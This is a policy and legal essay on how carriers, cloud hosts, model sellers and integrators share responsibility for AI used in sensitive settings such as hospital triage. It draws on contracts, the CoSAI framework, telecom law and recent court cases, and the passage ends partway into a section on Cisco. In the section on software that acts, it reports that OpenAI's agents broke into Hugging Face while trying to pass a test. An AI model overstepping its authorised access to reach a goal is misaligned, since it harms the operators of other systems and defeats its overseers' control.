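# What carriers, cloud hosts and integrators owe when AI is used in sensitive settings

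## Who stands between the model's maker and its user

An organisation that uses an AI model usually depends on several firms besides the one that trained it. A telephone or internet company carries the data. Others own the building that houses the computers, rent the computers out, or sell access to the model, and often a further firm fits the model into the customer's own systems. These firms are intermediaries. They supply the network, computers or integration work that the customer needs to run the system, but they neither trained the model nor decide what the customer does with it. Their obligations to other people matter most in sensitive deployments, meaning uses of AI in which error or abuse can kill people, damage their health, or deprive them of liberty or essential services, or which need computing on the scale of the most advanced models. Examples include uses in hospitals, police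 forces, armies, banks and power grids.

An invented example shows each firm's role. A hospital puts a triage assistant on its website to sort patients by urgency. An integrator, a firm that builds someone else's model into a customer's systems, made the assistant from another company's language model. The integrator rents the model and the computers from a cloud host, and the hospital reaches them over a carrier's network. One Friday night, a woman types that she feels sick, is sweating and has an aching jaw, which together can be signs of a heart attack. The assistant tells her to rest and see a doctor on Monday. Which of these organizations knew about this, which could have stopped it, and which earned money from it?

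### From the cable to the application

A carrier, such as a telephone, internet or satellite company, transmits data between others. It can see who its subscriber is, which addresses the traffic goes to, and the traffic's timing and volume. It normally cannot read the woman's message, because browsers and servers encrypt what they exchange. It could block the assistant's address or disconnect the hospital, but disconnection would also cut off laboratory results and perhaps the telephones. Carriers typically forbid unlawful use in their terms and reserve the right to suspend service, without promising to look for misuse. The hospital pays the carrier the same monthly fee regardless of the quality of the advice.

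The data-centre owner supplies space, electricity and cooling. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Markley, an American data-centre company, covers matters such as the load on a power circuit and the temperature of the aisles. At Equinix, a larger competitor, customers install their own cabinets inside locked mesh cages. So the owner knows who rents each cage and how much power it draws, but very little about what the machines inside are computing. It can cut the power or bar the door, which stops everything in the cage at once.

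Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits customers from using the service for illegal or harmful material and holds them responsible for everything their own users do. Equinix accepts no duty to monitor, but keeps the right to investigate and to suspend or terminate service. Digital Realty's *Acceptable Use Policy* has nearly the same terms and counts resellers and carriers as customers, so responsibility passes down through every tenant and subtenant. In the hospital's case, the tenant is the cloud provider, and the building's owner probably doesn't know about the hospital.

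The compute host rents out computing power or storage. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what hosts know about their customers. Hosts routinely hold names, payment details and IP addresses. They also record the hardware each customer ordered, the hours it ran, its power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some record how hard individual chips are working. Hosts do not normally collect the customer's code or data, and they design their systems so that they cannot. A host might therefore recognise a huge training run, but it could not tell whether a model's triage answers were safe.

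Heim and colleagues judged it easy for a host to cut off a customer, as hosts already do, but found in 2024 that a host could not single out one model or one misbehaving system without looking at the customer's code or data. In the example, the host would have to shut down the integrator's whole account, which would also cut off every other hospital the integrator serves.

The standard contract of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how a host's terms deal with misuse. In the version last revised in June 2026, AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. It may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or could expose AWS or a third party to liability. It may also end the agreement without cause with 30 days' notice.

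The customer must also defend and compensate AWS when outsiders bring claims over the use of the service by the customer or its users. Apart from such payments and the customer's bills, neither side's liability to the other can exceed what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous twelve months. Suppose the integrator paid $200,000 that year. If the woman's family sued AWS and won $5 million, the integrator would owe AWS the $5 million, so far as the law allows such a clause. If a fault at AWS harmed the integrator instead, the integrator could recover at most $200,000, and nothing for lost profits. The cap affects how the two companies divide a loss, but it does not limit what a court could award the family, who never signed the agreement.

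Many hosts also run ready-made models, their own or other firms', and charge for each use. Heim and colleagues exclude this kind of service from their definition of a compute provider. The difference matters because every question and answer passes through software that the seller operates. Microsoft builds filters into its model service to catch harmful inputs and outputs, including hate and "jailbreaks" (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). AWS tells customers of Bedrock, its equivalent service, that it may automatically check for violations of its own rules or the model maker's.

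Those checks look for abuse. A polite, fluent but mistaken sentence about jaw pain is unlikely to trigger them, so the woman's exchange could pass through the seller's machines without anyone there knowing. The seller could still withdraw the model or refuse medical uses. AWS instead sets conditions in its responsible AI policy, which also covers other firms' models. Customers who use AI for medical advice must assess the risks, test the system, arrange suitable human oversight, and describe their intended use if AWS asks. They and their users are responsible for all advice given and for "failures to take action". Microsoft similarly lists healthcare among the fields that call for care with AI agents, and leaves compliance with law and safety standards to the customer who builds the agent. Both sellers ask in writing for the kind of precaution that might have saved the woman, but neither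 promises to check that customers take it.

This layer would also be absent if the integrator had chosen an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on a suitable computer. The integrator would then need only rented machines, and the cloud host would again see only the chips and their electricity use.

The integrator knows the most, because it wrote the assistant's instructions, connected it to the hospital's records and decided whether a nurse would see each answer before the patient did. It also sold the hospital a product specifically for triage, while the carrier sold only a line. The integrator can read the conversations if the hospital lets it, and it can correct or withdraw the assistant without affecting anyone else's service. Integrators tend to negotiate their contracts customer by customer, so there is no public standard form comparable to AWS's.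 The closest equivalent is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. It makes the "application developer", CoSAI's name for this role, responsible for checking inputs, filtering outputs, limiting what data the system can reach and building a way for a person to halt it.

The hospital is still responsible, because it chose to put the assistant in front of patients. Claimants also tend to pursue the organisation they dealt with. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot misdescribed its bereavement policy. A Canadian court held the airline responsible, and it had to pay the customer $812.02.

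The lower a firm is in the technical stack, the less it can see of how the AI is used, and the more uninvolved people lose service when it cuts off a customer. That is a reason to expect more of integrators than of carriers, though it doesn't settle how much more.

### "Shared responsibility" and software that acts

The cloud industry already has a standard way to divide security work, in which duties generally fall on whoever performs the task. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits one physical machine among many customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud. A customer who rents a bare virtual server must update its operating system, configure its firewall and secure the applications on it. With a managed storage service, AWS also takes over the operating system, and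 the customer remains responsible for its data and for who can open it. Microsoft has extended the scheme to AI, with separate layers for the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and the way people use it.

This works well for security, which is most of what it covers. But nobody broke into the hospital's assistant. Even if AWS had guarded the building and the integrator had patched every server and encrypted every record, the woman would still have read advice to wait until Monday.

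The difficulty grows when the software can act as well as answer. Suppose the assistant can also book appointments and cancel ambulance requests. Before any nurse has seen the woman's message, it cancels the ambulance her neighbour called and books her in for Monday. Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer of infrastructure, while AI agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. A scheme for agents would have to settle who may do what, who can stop it, who can prove what happened and who pays. In one of their cases, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to pass a test. They point out that this was neither a malicious attack nor a simple error by an agent on a fully authorised path.

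The contract between AWS and its customer mostly settles responsibility between those two. The customer answers for all activity under its account, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. Responsibility is less clear when the hospital has a contract with the integrator, the integrator has one with the cloud host, and the cloud host has another with the model's maker. If the maker updates the model and the assistant begins to underrate jaw pain, each party may have kept its own contract, and it can still be unclear who should have tested the new version. CoSAI gives almost this example for healthcare, where organisations that haven't clearly assigned responsibility cannot work out who validates changes to a model.

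CoSAI's answer is to break the system into components and give each exactly one accountable party. For agents it adds a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5:

| Level of autonomy | What the triage assistant might do | Who answers for its behaviour, in CoSAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Supplies information, or takes single steps that a nurse starts | The hospital |
| 2–3 | Acts after a nurse approves its plan, or while a nurse watches | The integrator |
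| 4–5 | Acts alone, with a person handling exceptions or reviewing afterwards | The integrator together with the supplier of the agent platform |

CoSAI's scheme is a sensible attempt to move accountability towards the firms that can shape the agent's behaviour. But its bottom row fits badly with the rule of one accountable party, and it also conflicts with the contracts. Under AWS's responsible AI policy, the customer and its users remain responsible for what the system does, however little any human was involved. Because CoSAI's scheme is voluntary, a signed agreement will usually take precedence where the two differ. CoSAI seems to recognise this, since for level 5 it advises organisations to demand accountability clauses from the platform's supplier.

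### One company in several roles

The largest companies occupy several of these layers, though this section has so far treated each layer as a separate firm. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of the cloud market, and they supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the firms that rent from them.

SpaceX is a newer example. It develops the Grok models, but it rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a rival developer, for $1.25 billion a month after technical trouble linking the site to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that such rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue by November. SpaceX's role therefore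 depends on the deployment. It is the model maker where a customer uses Grok, and a compute host where Anthropic's models run on its machines.

In the hospital's case, a cloud that only rents out machines is a host. If it sells access to the model by the call, it also operates the model and sets rules for its use. If its engineers adapt the assistant to the hospital's systems, they are doing an integrator's work, and if they substantially retrain a model for distribution, CoSAI would count the cloud among the model's providers. Calling such a company "only the host" misdescribes what it knows, and it can also hide the company's financial interests. A cloud whose parent owns part of the model's maker gains twice from every sale and loses twice when it cuts a customer off, so it has a reason to be lenient. A cloud that sells its own triage product may instead be tempted to find safety problems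 in a competitor's.

### Some legal terms

Much of the argument is about which of the law's older categories for intermediaries fits these firms. A common carrier must by law serve everyone on fair and equal terms, and usually has limited liability for what it carries. If cloud hosts were common carriers, the integrator's host could not refuse to serve the integrator because it disliked medical AI, and in return it would seldom be liable for the woman's injury. A safe harbour protects an intermediary from liability for what its users do if it meets stated conditions, such as removing unlawful material once someone reports it.

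Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. It often depends on what the helper knew, which gives a firm a reason to avoid learning about the wrong.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to establish who a customer is, who controls it and, in stricter forms, what it does with the service. Banks have long carried out such checks to prevent money laundering, and Heim and colleagues take them as a model for very large computing customers. A cloud host would learn from such a check that its customer makes medical software, but not that the software misreads jaw pain.

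The European Union's AI Act uses a different pair of terms. A provider develops an AI system or puts its name on one, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. On the simplest reading, the integrator is the provider of the triage assistant, the hospital is its deployer, and a carrier or host that supplies only lines and machines is neither.

People who accept all of these facts still disagree about what intermediaries should do. Some think infrastructure providers should serve every lawful customer on equal terms, as telephone networks do. Others hold that intermediaries should not be liable for what their customers do. Heim and colleagues, among others, want compute hosts to screen their largest customers and report to governments, as part of a wider role in securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Others would make each firm along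 the supply chain responsible for the part it can change. Those who start from human rights say that an intermediary should refuse to support serious abuses even when the law permits them and the customer is a government. Their opponents say that the customer state should decide which uses to allow, through its own laws and institutions, and that a supplier should not overrule it.

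## The view that infrastructure should serve everyone on equal terms

Supporters of neutral carriage think a company running essential infrastructure should serve every lawful customer on the same terms. Legislatures, regulators and courts would decide which uses of AI are lawful, and the company would serve those uses without judging them. Most people already expect this of phone companies, and few would think it responsible for one to cut off a hospital because an executive disapproved of its triage policy.

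### The case for neutrality

The argument starts from how few suppliers there are. AWS has about 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google 14%, according to figures cited in Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (2026). An outage at Microsoft from 12 to 14 November 2026 affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Because customers depend on these suppliers, a cloud company that chose to drop one could cause similar disruption deliberately.

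A dropped customer can in principle move to another cloud, and AWS's contract gives it 30 days when AWS ends the agreement without cause. But Ramzanali says moving can take weeks or months. Staff must retrain on the new cloud's tools, and programmers must rewrite code and rebuild the connections to other companies' software. Large cloud providers have also charged "egress fees" for taking data out, though some have said they will phase out these fees. The hospital could therefore lose its triage assistant well before the integrator rebuilt it elsewhere.

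A host's refusal also lacks the safeguards of a public decision. If a legislature bans AI triage without a nurse, the ban is public, it binds every hospital and every host, and a court can review it. A host that refuses to support such triage does not have to give reasons, and the patients have no say. The host could also refuse to serve a police force because its own staff dislike the force's methods, or a civil-liberties group because the police dislike it.

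Hosts also have commercial interests that can conflict with treating customers equally. Ramzanali cites a finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that one large cloud had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner. Amazon reportedly refused to let WarnerMedia launch HBO Max on Fire TV unless WarnerMedia extended its AWS contract. Companies have long complained that AWS copies products its customers build on its machines. When a host with such interests cites safety in refusing a customer, outsiders will struggle to tell whether safety was the reason.

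I think this argument is strong where the law already deals adequately with the dangerous use. It is much weaker where legislators have not yet acted or where the government is the customer, because a neutral host would then support the dangerous use.

### The carrier's bargain

Ramzanali traces the duty to serve to the Roman Empire and medieval Europe, and its modern American form to the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Railways had been charging some customers more for a short journey than others paid for a longer one on the same line, typically where the short route had no competitor. Congress required "reasonable and just" prices, restricted this kind of discrimination and made the railways publish their rates. In 1934 it applied similar rules to telecommunications. Under the 1934 Act, common carriers must charge fair and nondiscriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to their networks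 and pay into a fund for universal service, according to a 2025 federal appeals court ruling on internet providers (*In re MCP No. 185*, Sixth Circuit).

The law forbids only unreasonable discrimination. A carrier may charge more for a line that costs more to build, and it may disconnect a subscriber who doesn't pay. But it may not treat two similar customers differently because one of them competes with the carrier.

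In return, companies that carried messages gained some protection from liability. Carriers of goods traditionally had to pay for almost anything they lost or broke, but the US Supreme Court was more lenient with telegraph companies in *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894). A wool trader had sent his agent a coded telegram containing the word "bay", which meant "I have bought". It arrived as "buy", so the agent bought wool. The Court held that telegraph companies must serve all customers alike, but it let Western Union limit its liability to the price of the telegram because the trader had not paid extra to have the message repeated back and checked. Similarly, in *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), New York's highest court held that the phone company was not liable for defamatory recordings that a subscriber played to callers.

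The duty and the protection support each other. A company that must accept every customer, and may not listen to the calls, cannot fairly pay for everything its callers say. If it did have to pay, it would want to refuse anyone who looked risky. (Whether intermediaries deserve immunity for their users' acts without any duty to serve is a separate dispute.)

### Why the bargain does not cover most AI infrastructure

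American law attaches these duties to a type of service. In 1996 Congress defined "telecommunications" as transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this service to the public is a common carrier. An "information service" offers a capability for handling information, such as generating, storing, transforming, processing or retrieving it, and selling one does not make a company a common carrier.

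A telephone call is telecommunications, because the words come out as they went in. Internet access is harder to classify, since the provider moves data from place to place but also gives its subscribers the means to find and retrieve it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, has changed its mind about this repeatedly:

- For nearly 20 years after the 1996 Act, it treated internet access as an information service.
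- In 2015 it reclassified access as telecommunications so that it could impose net neutrality, a set of rules that stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content or selling priority to some websites.
- In 2018 it went back to its old view.
- In 2024 it restored the 2015 classification, though it waived most of the traditional carrier rules, including control of prices.

Courts upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 decisions, although the two contradict each other, because under the *Chevron* doctrine judges deferred to an agency's permissible reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, and as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* explains, the FCC's 2024 rules then faced review without that deference. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself, held that internet providers offer an information service,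 and set the rules aside. The legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called the decision "a major setback for consumers, competition, and the Open Internet" in the group's *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*.

The judges were not ruling on cloud hosts, but the definitions make it hard to treat cloud hosts as common carriers. A cloud host rents out storage and processing, and the definition of an information service includes both. If the host also runs a model, the woman in the hospital example sends a sentence about her jaw and gets a different sentence back, which is hardly transmission without change. Data-centre owners and integrators don't sell transmission to the public either. The federal duty to serve still covers ordinary telephone calls to the hospital, but not the hospital's internet connection. Requiring cloud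 hosts in the United States to be neutral would therefore probably take a new statute, even with a sympathetic FCC.

### A plan to regulate clouds like utilities

Ramzanali's proposal, which Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator published in September 2025, includes the text of such a statute. The statute has six rules for companies of any size that sell cloud infrastructure or platforms.

| Rule | What it would require | The conflict or risk it answers |
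|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Within a year, cloud companies give up any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software | Clouds supply, compete with and invest in their own customers |
| Neutrality | Similar customers, including the cloud's own affiliates, get the same access, prices and quality; clouds publish prices and their policies on refusing service | Clouds favour their partners, give private discounts and tie unrelated products together |
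| Portability and interoperability | Clouds hand over a customer's data free of charge and connect with rival clouds | Customers cannot credibly threaten to leave |
| Critical-infrastructure status | The Department of Homeland Security treats cloud computing as a critical sector of its own | Outages and attacks spread through much of society |
| Limits on foreign ownership | No foreign adversary controls a cloud, with 25% of the shares counting as control; all directors are US citizens | A hostile state could gain influence over the machines |
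| Know-your-customer checks | Clouds verify the identity of certain foreign customers | Foreign customers could misuse rented machines |

Separation is the most drastic of these. The draft bill treats the owner of a cloud as a cloud company too, so Amazon could not keep both AWS and its AI businesses. It would also have to give up any influence over strategy that came with its $8 billion investment in Anthropic. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than its parts and some customers avoid a cloud whose parent competes with them.

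Under the bill, a different company would have to sell access to models, so the host would no longer see the questions and answers. This separation would give the host less reason to favour one customer over another, but it would also make the host less able to notice abuse.

The neutrality rule is weaker than the old duty to serve. The draft forbids discrimination "among similarly situated users", so a provider could still refuse all of them. A cloud host could presumably ban AI triage if it banned everyone's and published the policy. It could not drop one hospital's integrator while serving another that does the same work. I think this is a sensible middle position, because a host could still act on a general judgement about danger but could not easily use "safety" as a pretext for refusing a rival.

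Much would depend on which customers count as similar. Ramzanali's own summary limits the protection to customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", but the operative clause of the draft bill omits those words. The bill also lets injured customers sue for three times their losses. Because a cloud provider could face a large claim under the bill for wrongly refusing a customer but none for carelessly serving a dangerous one, a cautious lawyer would advise it to serve customers it has doubts about.

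The bill also bans volume discounts and free cloud credits. Ramzanali sees both as ways to lock customers in, but startups and university researchers use the credits, and some would pay more at first.

Ramzanali would still require neutral cloud providers to check their customers' identities. He wants the Commerce Department to finalise the know-your-customer rule it proposed in 2024, after removing a requirement to report the training of large AI models. In some emergencies, providers would also treat the state differently from other customers. Critical-infrastructure status would help the government use its powers under the Defense Production Act, for example to allocate cloud capacity for defence.

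### Europe's gatekeeper rules

The European Union's approach is narrower. On 8 December 2026 it designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services the Act covers. The European Commission explains in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* that the two are the largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary technical features that make it hard for businesses to switch. It adds that heavy investment in AI services reinforces their position.

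Neither cloud had met the Act's usual numerical test, which includes thresholds of 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Clouds mostly sell through contracts with large organisations, so individual users are hard to count. The Commission instead used its power to designate a company after a market investigation.

Both companies have six months, until June 2027, to comply. Kirkwood picks out two obligations that apply to them directly. Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between the software and services they reach through its platform. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time data portability, which would help a customer move to another cloud. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover. Few of the Act's other articles were written with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well the Act can regulate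 cloud services. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon has said it will challenge the designation in court and that Microsoft has criticised the omission of Google's cloud.

These two obligations make it easier for customers to leave a cloud host, but they don't prevent the host from closing an account. If AWS closed the integrator's account, the integrator could move its data sooner but would still have to rebuild the assistant. Even so, easier switching somewhat weakens the argument for a duty to serve, because one host's refusal would matter much less if customers could change clouds in an afternoon.

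### What phone companies must refuse

Telephone law is the model for neutral carriage, but it has never required carriers to connect every call. American carriers must block some illegal robocalls and help show whether a caller is using a false number.

Carriers authenticate caller ID with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which federal rules have required on internet-based phone networks since June 2021, with some exceptions. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digitally signed statement of what it knows about the caller. An A grade means the carrier originated the call, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number on display. A B grade means the carrier knows the customer but has not verified that link. A C grade means the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad. The carrier at the receiving end checks the signature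 and uses the grade, with other information, to protect its subscribers from unwanted calls.

This system failed in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters with a message in an AI clone of President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state party chair, who had no part in the calls and was leading a campaign to get people to write in Biden's name.

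The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces how the calls reached the network. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, hired a company called Voice Broadcasting, which used another company, Life Corporation. Life sent calls through the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of them onto the public phone network, all with an A grade. The false grades made carriers further along less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

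Lingo had therefore vouched for Life's link to a number that Lingo had not assigned to it. *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), the FCC's settlement of the case, lists Lingo's reasons. Life had certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their numbers. Lingo also relied on its past research into Life and on 16 years of Life's traffic. It took no further steps to check whether Life's customers could legitimately use the number.

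The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty in May 2024. Lingo settled for $1 million that August and admitted the facts about how it had graded the calls. The penalty was for incorrect grades, not for failing to recognise a fake voice, and the settlement does not require Lingo to listen to anyone's calls. Lingo may now give an A only to calls from numbers it supplied to the caller. It must collect documents on the identity and address of customers who buy the kind of connection Life used, find out what business they are in, and confirm that they have no rulings against them over robocalls. It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls.

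I think the Lingo case supports the argument for neutrality more than it weakens it. Lingo's new checks apply to all customers of the same kind and depend on facts that a carrier can verify without reading messages. The law defines which calls are illegal. A cloud host could follow similar rules without choosing among lawful uses.

The chain of companies is more troubling. Lingo knew Life well, but Life was acting for Voice Broadcasting, which was acting for Kramer. A cloud host may likewise know its integrator but not which hospital or police force is using the product. Checking the direct customer does little if the carrier then takes that customer's word about everyone else in the chain.

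### The robocall rules in 2026

The general duty is still broad. Carriers that originate calls must take "affirmative, effective" measures to know their customers and exercise due diligence to keep illegal traffic off their services. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the FCC complains that some carriers do not do enough and proposes to specify what the duty requires. The commissioners approved the proposal 3–0 on 30 April, according to the law-firm alert *FCC Proposes Stronger "Know Your Customer" Rules* (2026).

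Under the proposal, carriers would have to collect and verify specific details, such as a customer's name and physical address, before starting service. They would keep the records for four years after the customer left and check again when warning signs appeared, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive "know your customer" obligations for originating providers* (2026). The FCC also proposed per-call penalties. It asked whether carriers that use effective AI screening should receive a safe harbour, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) reports. In May the FCC (2026) added a "know your upstream provider" proposal, which covers the carriers from which a company accepts calls. This comes closer to addressing the weakness in the Lingo case, where there were several companies between Lingo and the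 caller.

The FCC has removed some companies from the network. Law360's *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* reports that the agency barred a Denver-based provider that had never satisfied it about its plans to stop illegal calls. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the agency voted to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to American phone numbers, to prevent scam calls and espionage.

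Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls each month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. Determined callers can evidently still get through after more than five years of mandatory caller authentication, though we can't tell from that figure how many illegal calls there would be without it.

The checks also rely on the false number that an illegal robocall often shows, which a carrier can investigate without hearing the message. Many AI harms come with no such sign. The hospital's triage assistant has a real owner, a valid account and a lawful purpose, so it would pass every such check. To protect the woman, the law would have to put a duty on someone who could test the assistant's advice.

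## The view that intermediaries should not answer for what their customers do

Some people think that carriers and hosts should be free to refuse customers, yet should not be liable for what their customers do. Anyone injured by a customer would have to sue that customer. In the hospital example, the woman's family could sue the hospital and perhaps the integrator, but could not sue the cloud host merely because the assistant ran on its machines.

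The dispute is about secondary liability. Product liability, under which a company answers for defects in what it sells, is a separate matter.

### The case for immunity

General-purpose services have millions of users, most of whom do nothing wrong. Cox Communications, an American internet provider, has about six million subscribers. Some of them download music illegally, just as some telephone subscribers plan burglaries over the phone. Cox gives these people the same service it gives everyone else. They chose to break the law, and the music's owners can already sue them.

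Most people would make an exception for a provider that knows what a customer is doing. Supporters of immunity reply that "knowing" usually means having received a complaint, which may be mistaken or malicious. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, so a single song could cost the provider as much as a subscriber paying $50 a month would pay in 250 years. A provider facing that risk would disconnect people as soon as anyone complained about them. Similarly, a competitor of the hospital's integrator could tell the cloud host that the triage assistant was dangerous. The host has no doctors to check the claim, so its safest response would be to close the account.

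Liability based on knowledge also discourages a host from looking for abuse, whereas a host that pays nothing for knowing can investigate more freely.

The argument is weakest where the victim has nobody else to sue. The customer may be anonymous, bankrupt or in another country, while the host is easy to find and could end the harm by closing one account. Immunity also removes a financial reason to act, even when doing so would take little effort. The music industry made both points against Cox.

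### Cox v. Sony

The leading American decision is *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the U.S. Supreme Court issued on 25 March 2026. Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal copying online and traces it to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to infringe copyright.

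Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. After 13 notices, it could end the service altogether. Cox said that its warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the infringement identified. The music companies answered that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while terminating hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

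In 2019 a jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The jury accepted theories of vicarious liability, which applies to someone who profits directly from an infringement and could have supervised the infringer, and contributory liability, which applies to someone who encourages or assists the infringement.

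The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that an appeals court rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because the company charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did, and so did not profit directly from their piracy. (Cloud hosts often charge by the hour or by the call, which might make this defence harder for them.) The court set aside the damages but upheld contributory liability, because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew would infringe.

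The Supreme Court reversed that too. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this in just two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), file-sharing companies had promoted their software as a tool for copying music illegally.
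- **Tailoring.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself won on this point in 1984, when copyright owners sued over its Betamax video recorder. People could use the machine lawfully, to record a television programme and watch it later.

Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable.

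Law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the Court's opinion seems to reject the older test of "knowledge plus material contribution". The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make copyright suits harder to win against AI companies whose users generate infringing material.

### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She argued that earlier decisions had left room for other kinds of secondary liability, including common-law liability for aiding and abetting.

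She also argued that the majority had made an act of Congress pointless. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives internet providers a safe harbour if they have a reasonable policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. Providers have little reason to qualify for it if they face no liability anyway. Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer do anything. Thomas replied that the safe harbour only created a defence, and that Congress had said failing to qualify should not count against a provider.

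Sotomayor imagined a man who walks into a shop and asks for an internet connection because the town's other provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without risking liability. The example is strong because much of the case for immunity rests on how little providers know about their customers, and this provider knows what its customer intends.

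She would still have found Cox not liable, because a notice identified an internet connection, not the person using it. The infringer might be anyone in a household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's connections serve hospitals, university housing or smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own.

That reasoning would protect a cloud host less well, because the host usually has one identified customer who controls what the rented machines run. If a bank proved to the host that a particular account was running a fraud, there would be no neighbour who might be responsible instead. On Sotomayor's approach, the host might be liable for continuing to serve that account.

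The majority's rule would not automatically protect it either, because the Court was interpreting copyright law. Claims about fraud, injury or death arise under other laws, which have their own rules on helping a wrongdoer.

### Terrorists and gun dealers

Sotomayor drew her account of aiding and abetting from two recent Supreme Court cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that social media companies had helped ISIS carry out a terrorist attack. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts, and that the companies removed too few of its accounts.

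The Court held that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in a wrongful act to help it succeed, and that the platforms' indifference to what ISIS did with its accounts did not meet this standard. The platforms had not given ISIS special treatment, and their services were too remotely connected to the attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling guns illegally. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law.

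AI often reaches its users through a similar chain. Suppose a cloud host rents machines to an integrator that sells software to 40 police forces. The host may know that at least one force will probably misuse the software, but under *Smith & Wesson*, such general knowledge would rarely make it an accomplice.

The legal position changes when an intermediary knows specifically what a customer will do. Sotomayor explained that under the common law, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person can be liable for the shooting, even without wanting it to happen. A host that knew with equal certainty what one customer would do would be in a much worse legal position than Twitter was.

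### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) allege much more than indifference. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, sued the network-equipment company Cisco in 2011. No court has tested their allegations at trial, and Sotomayor's dissent takes them as true only because the case was still at an early stage.

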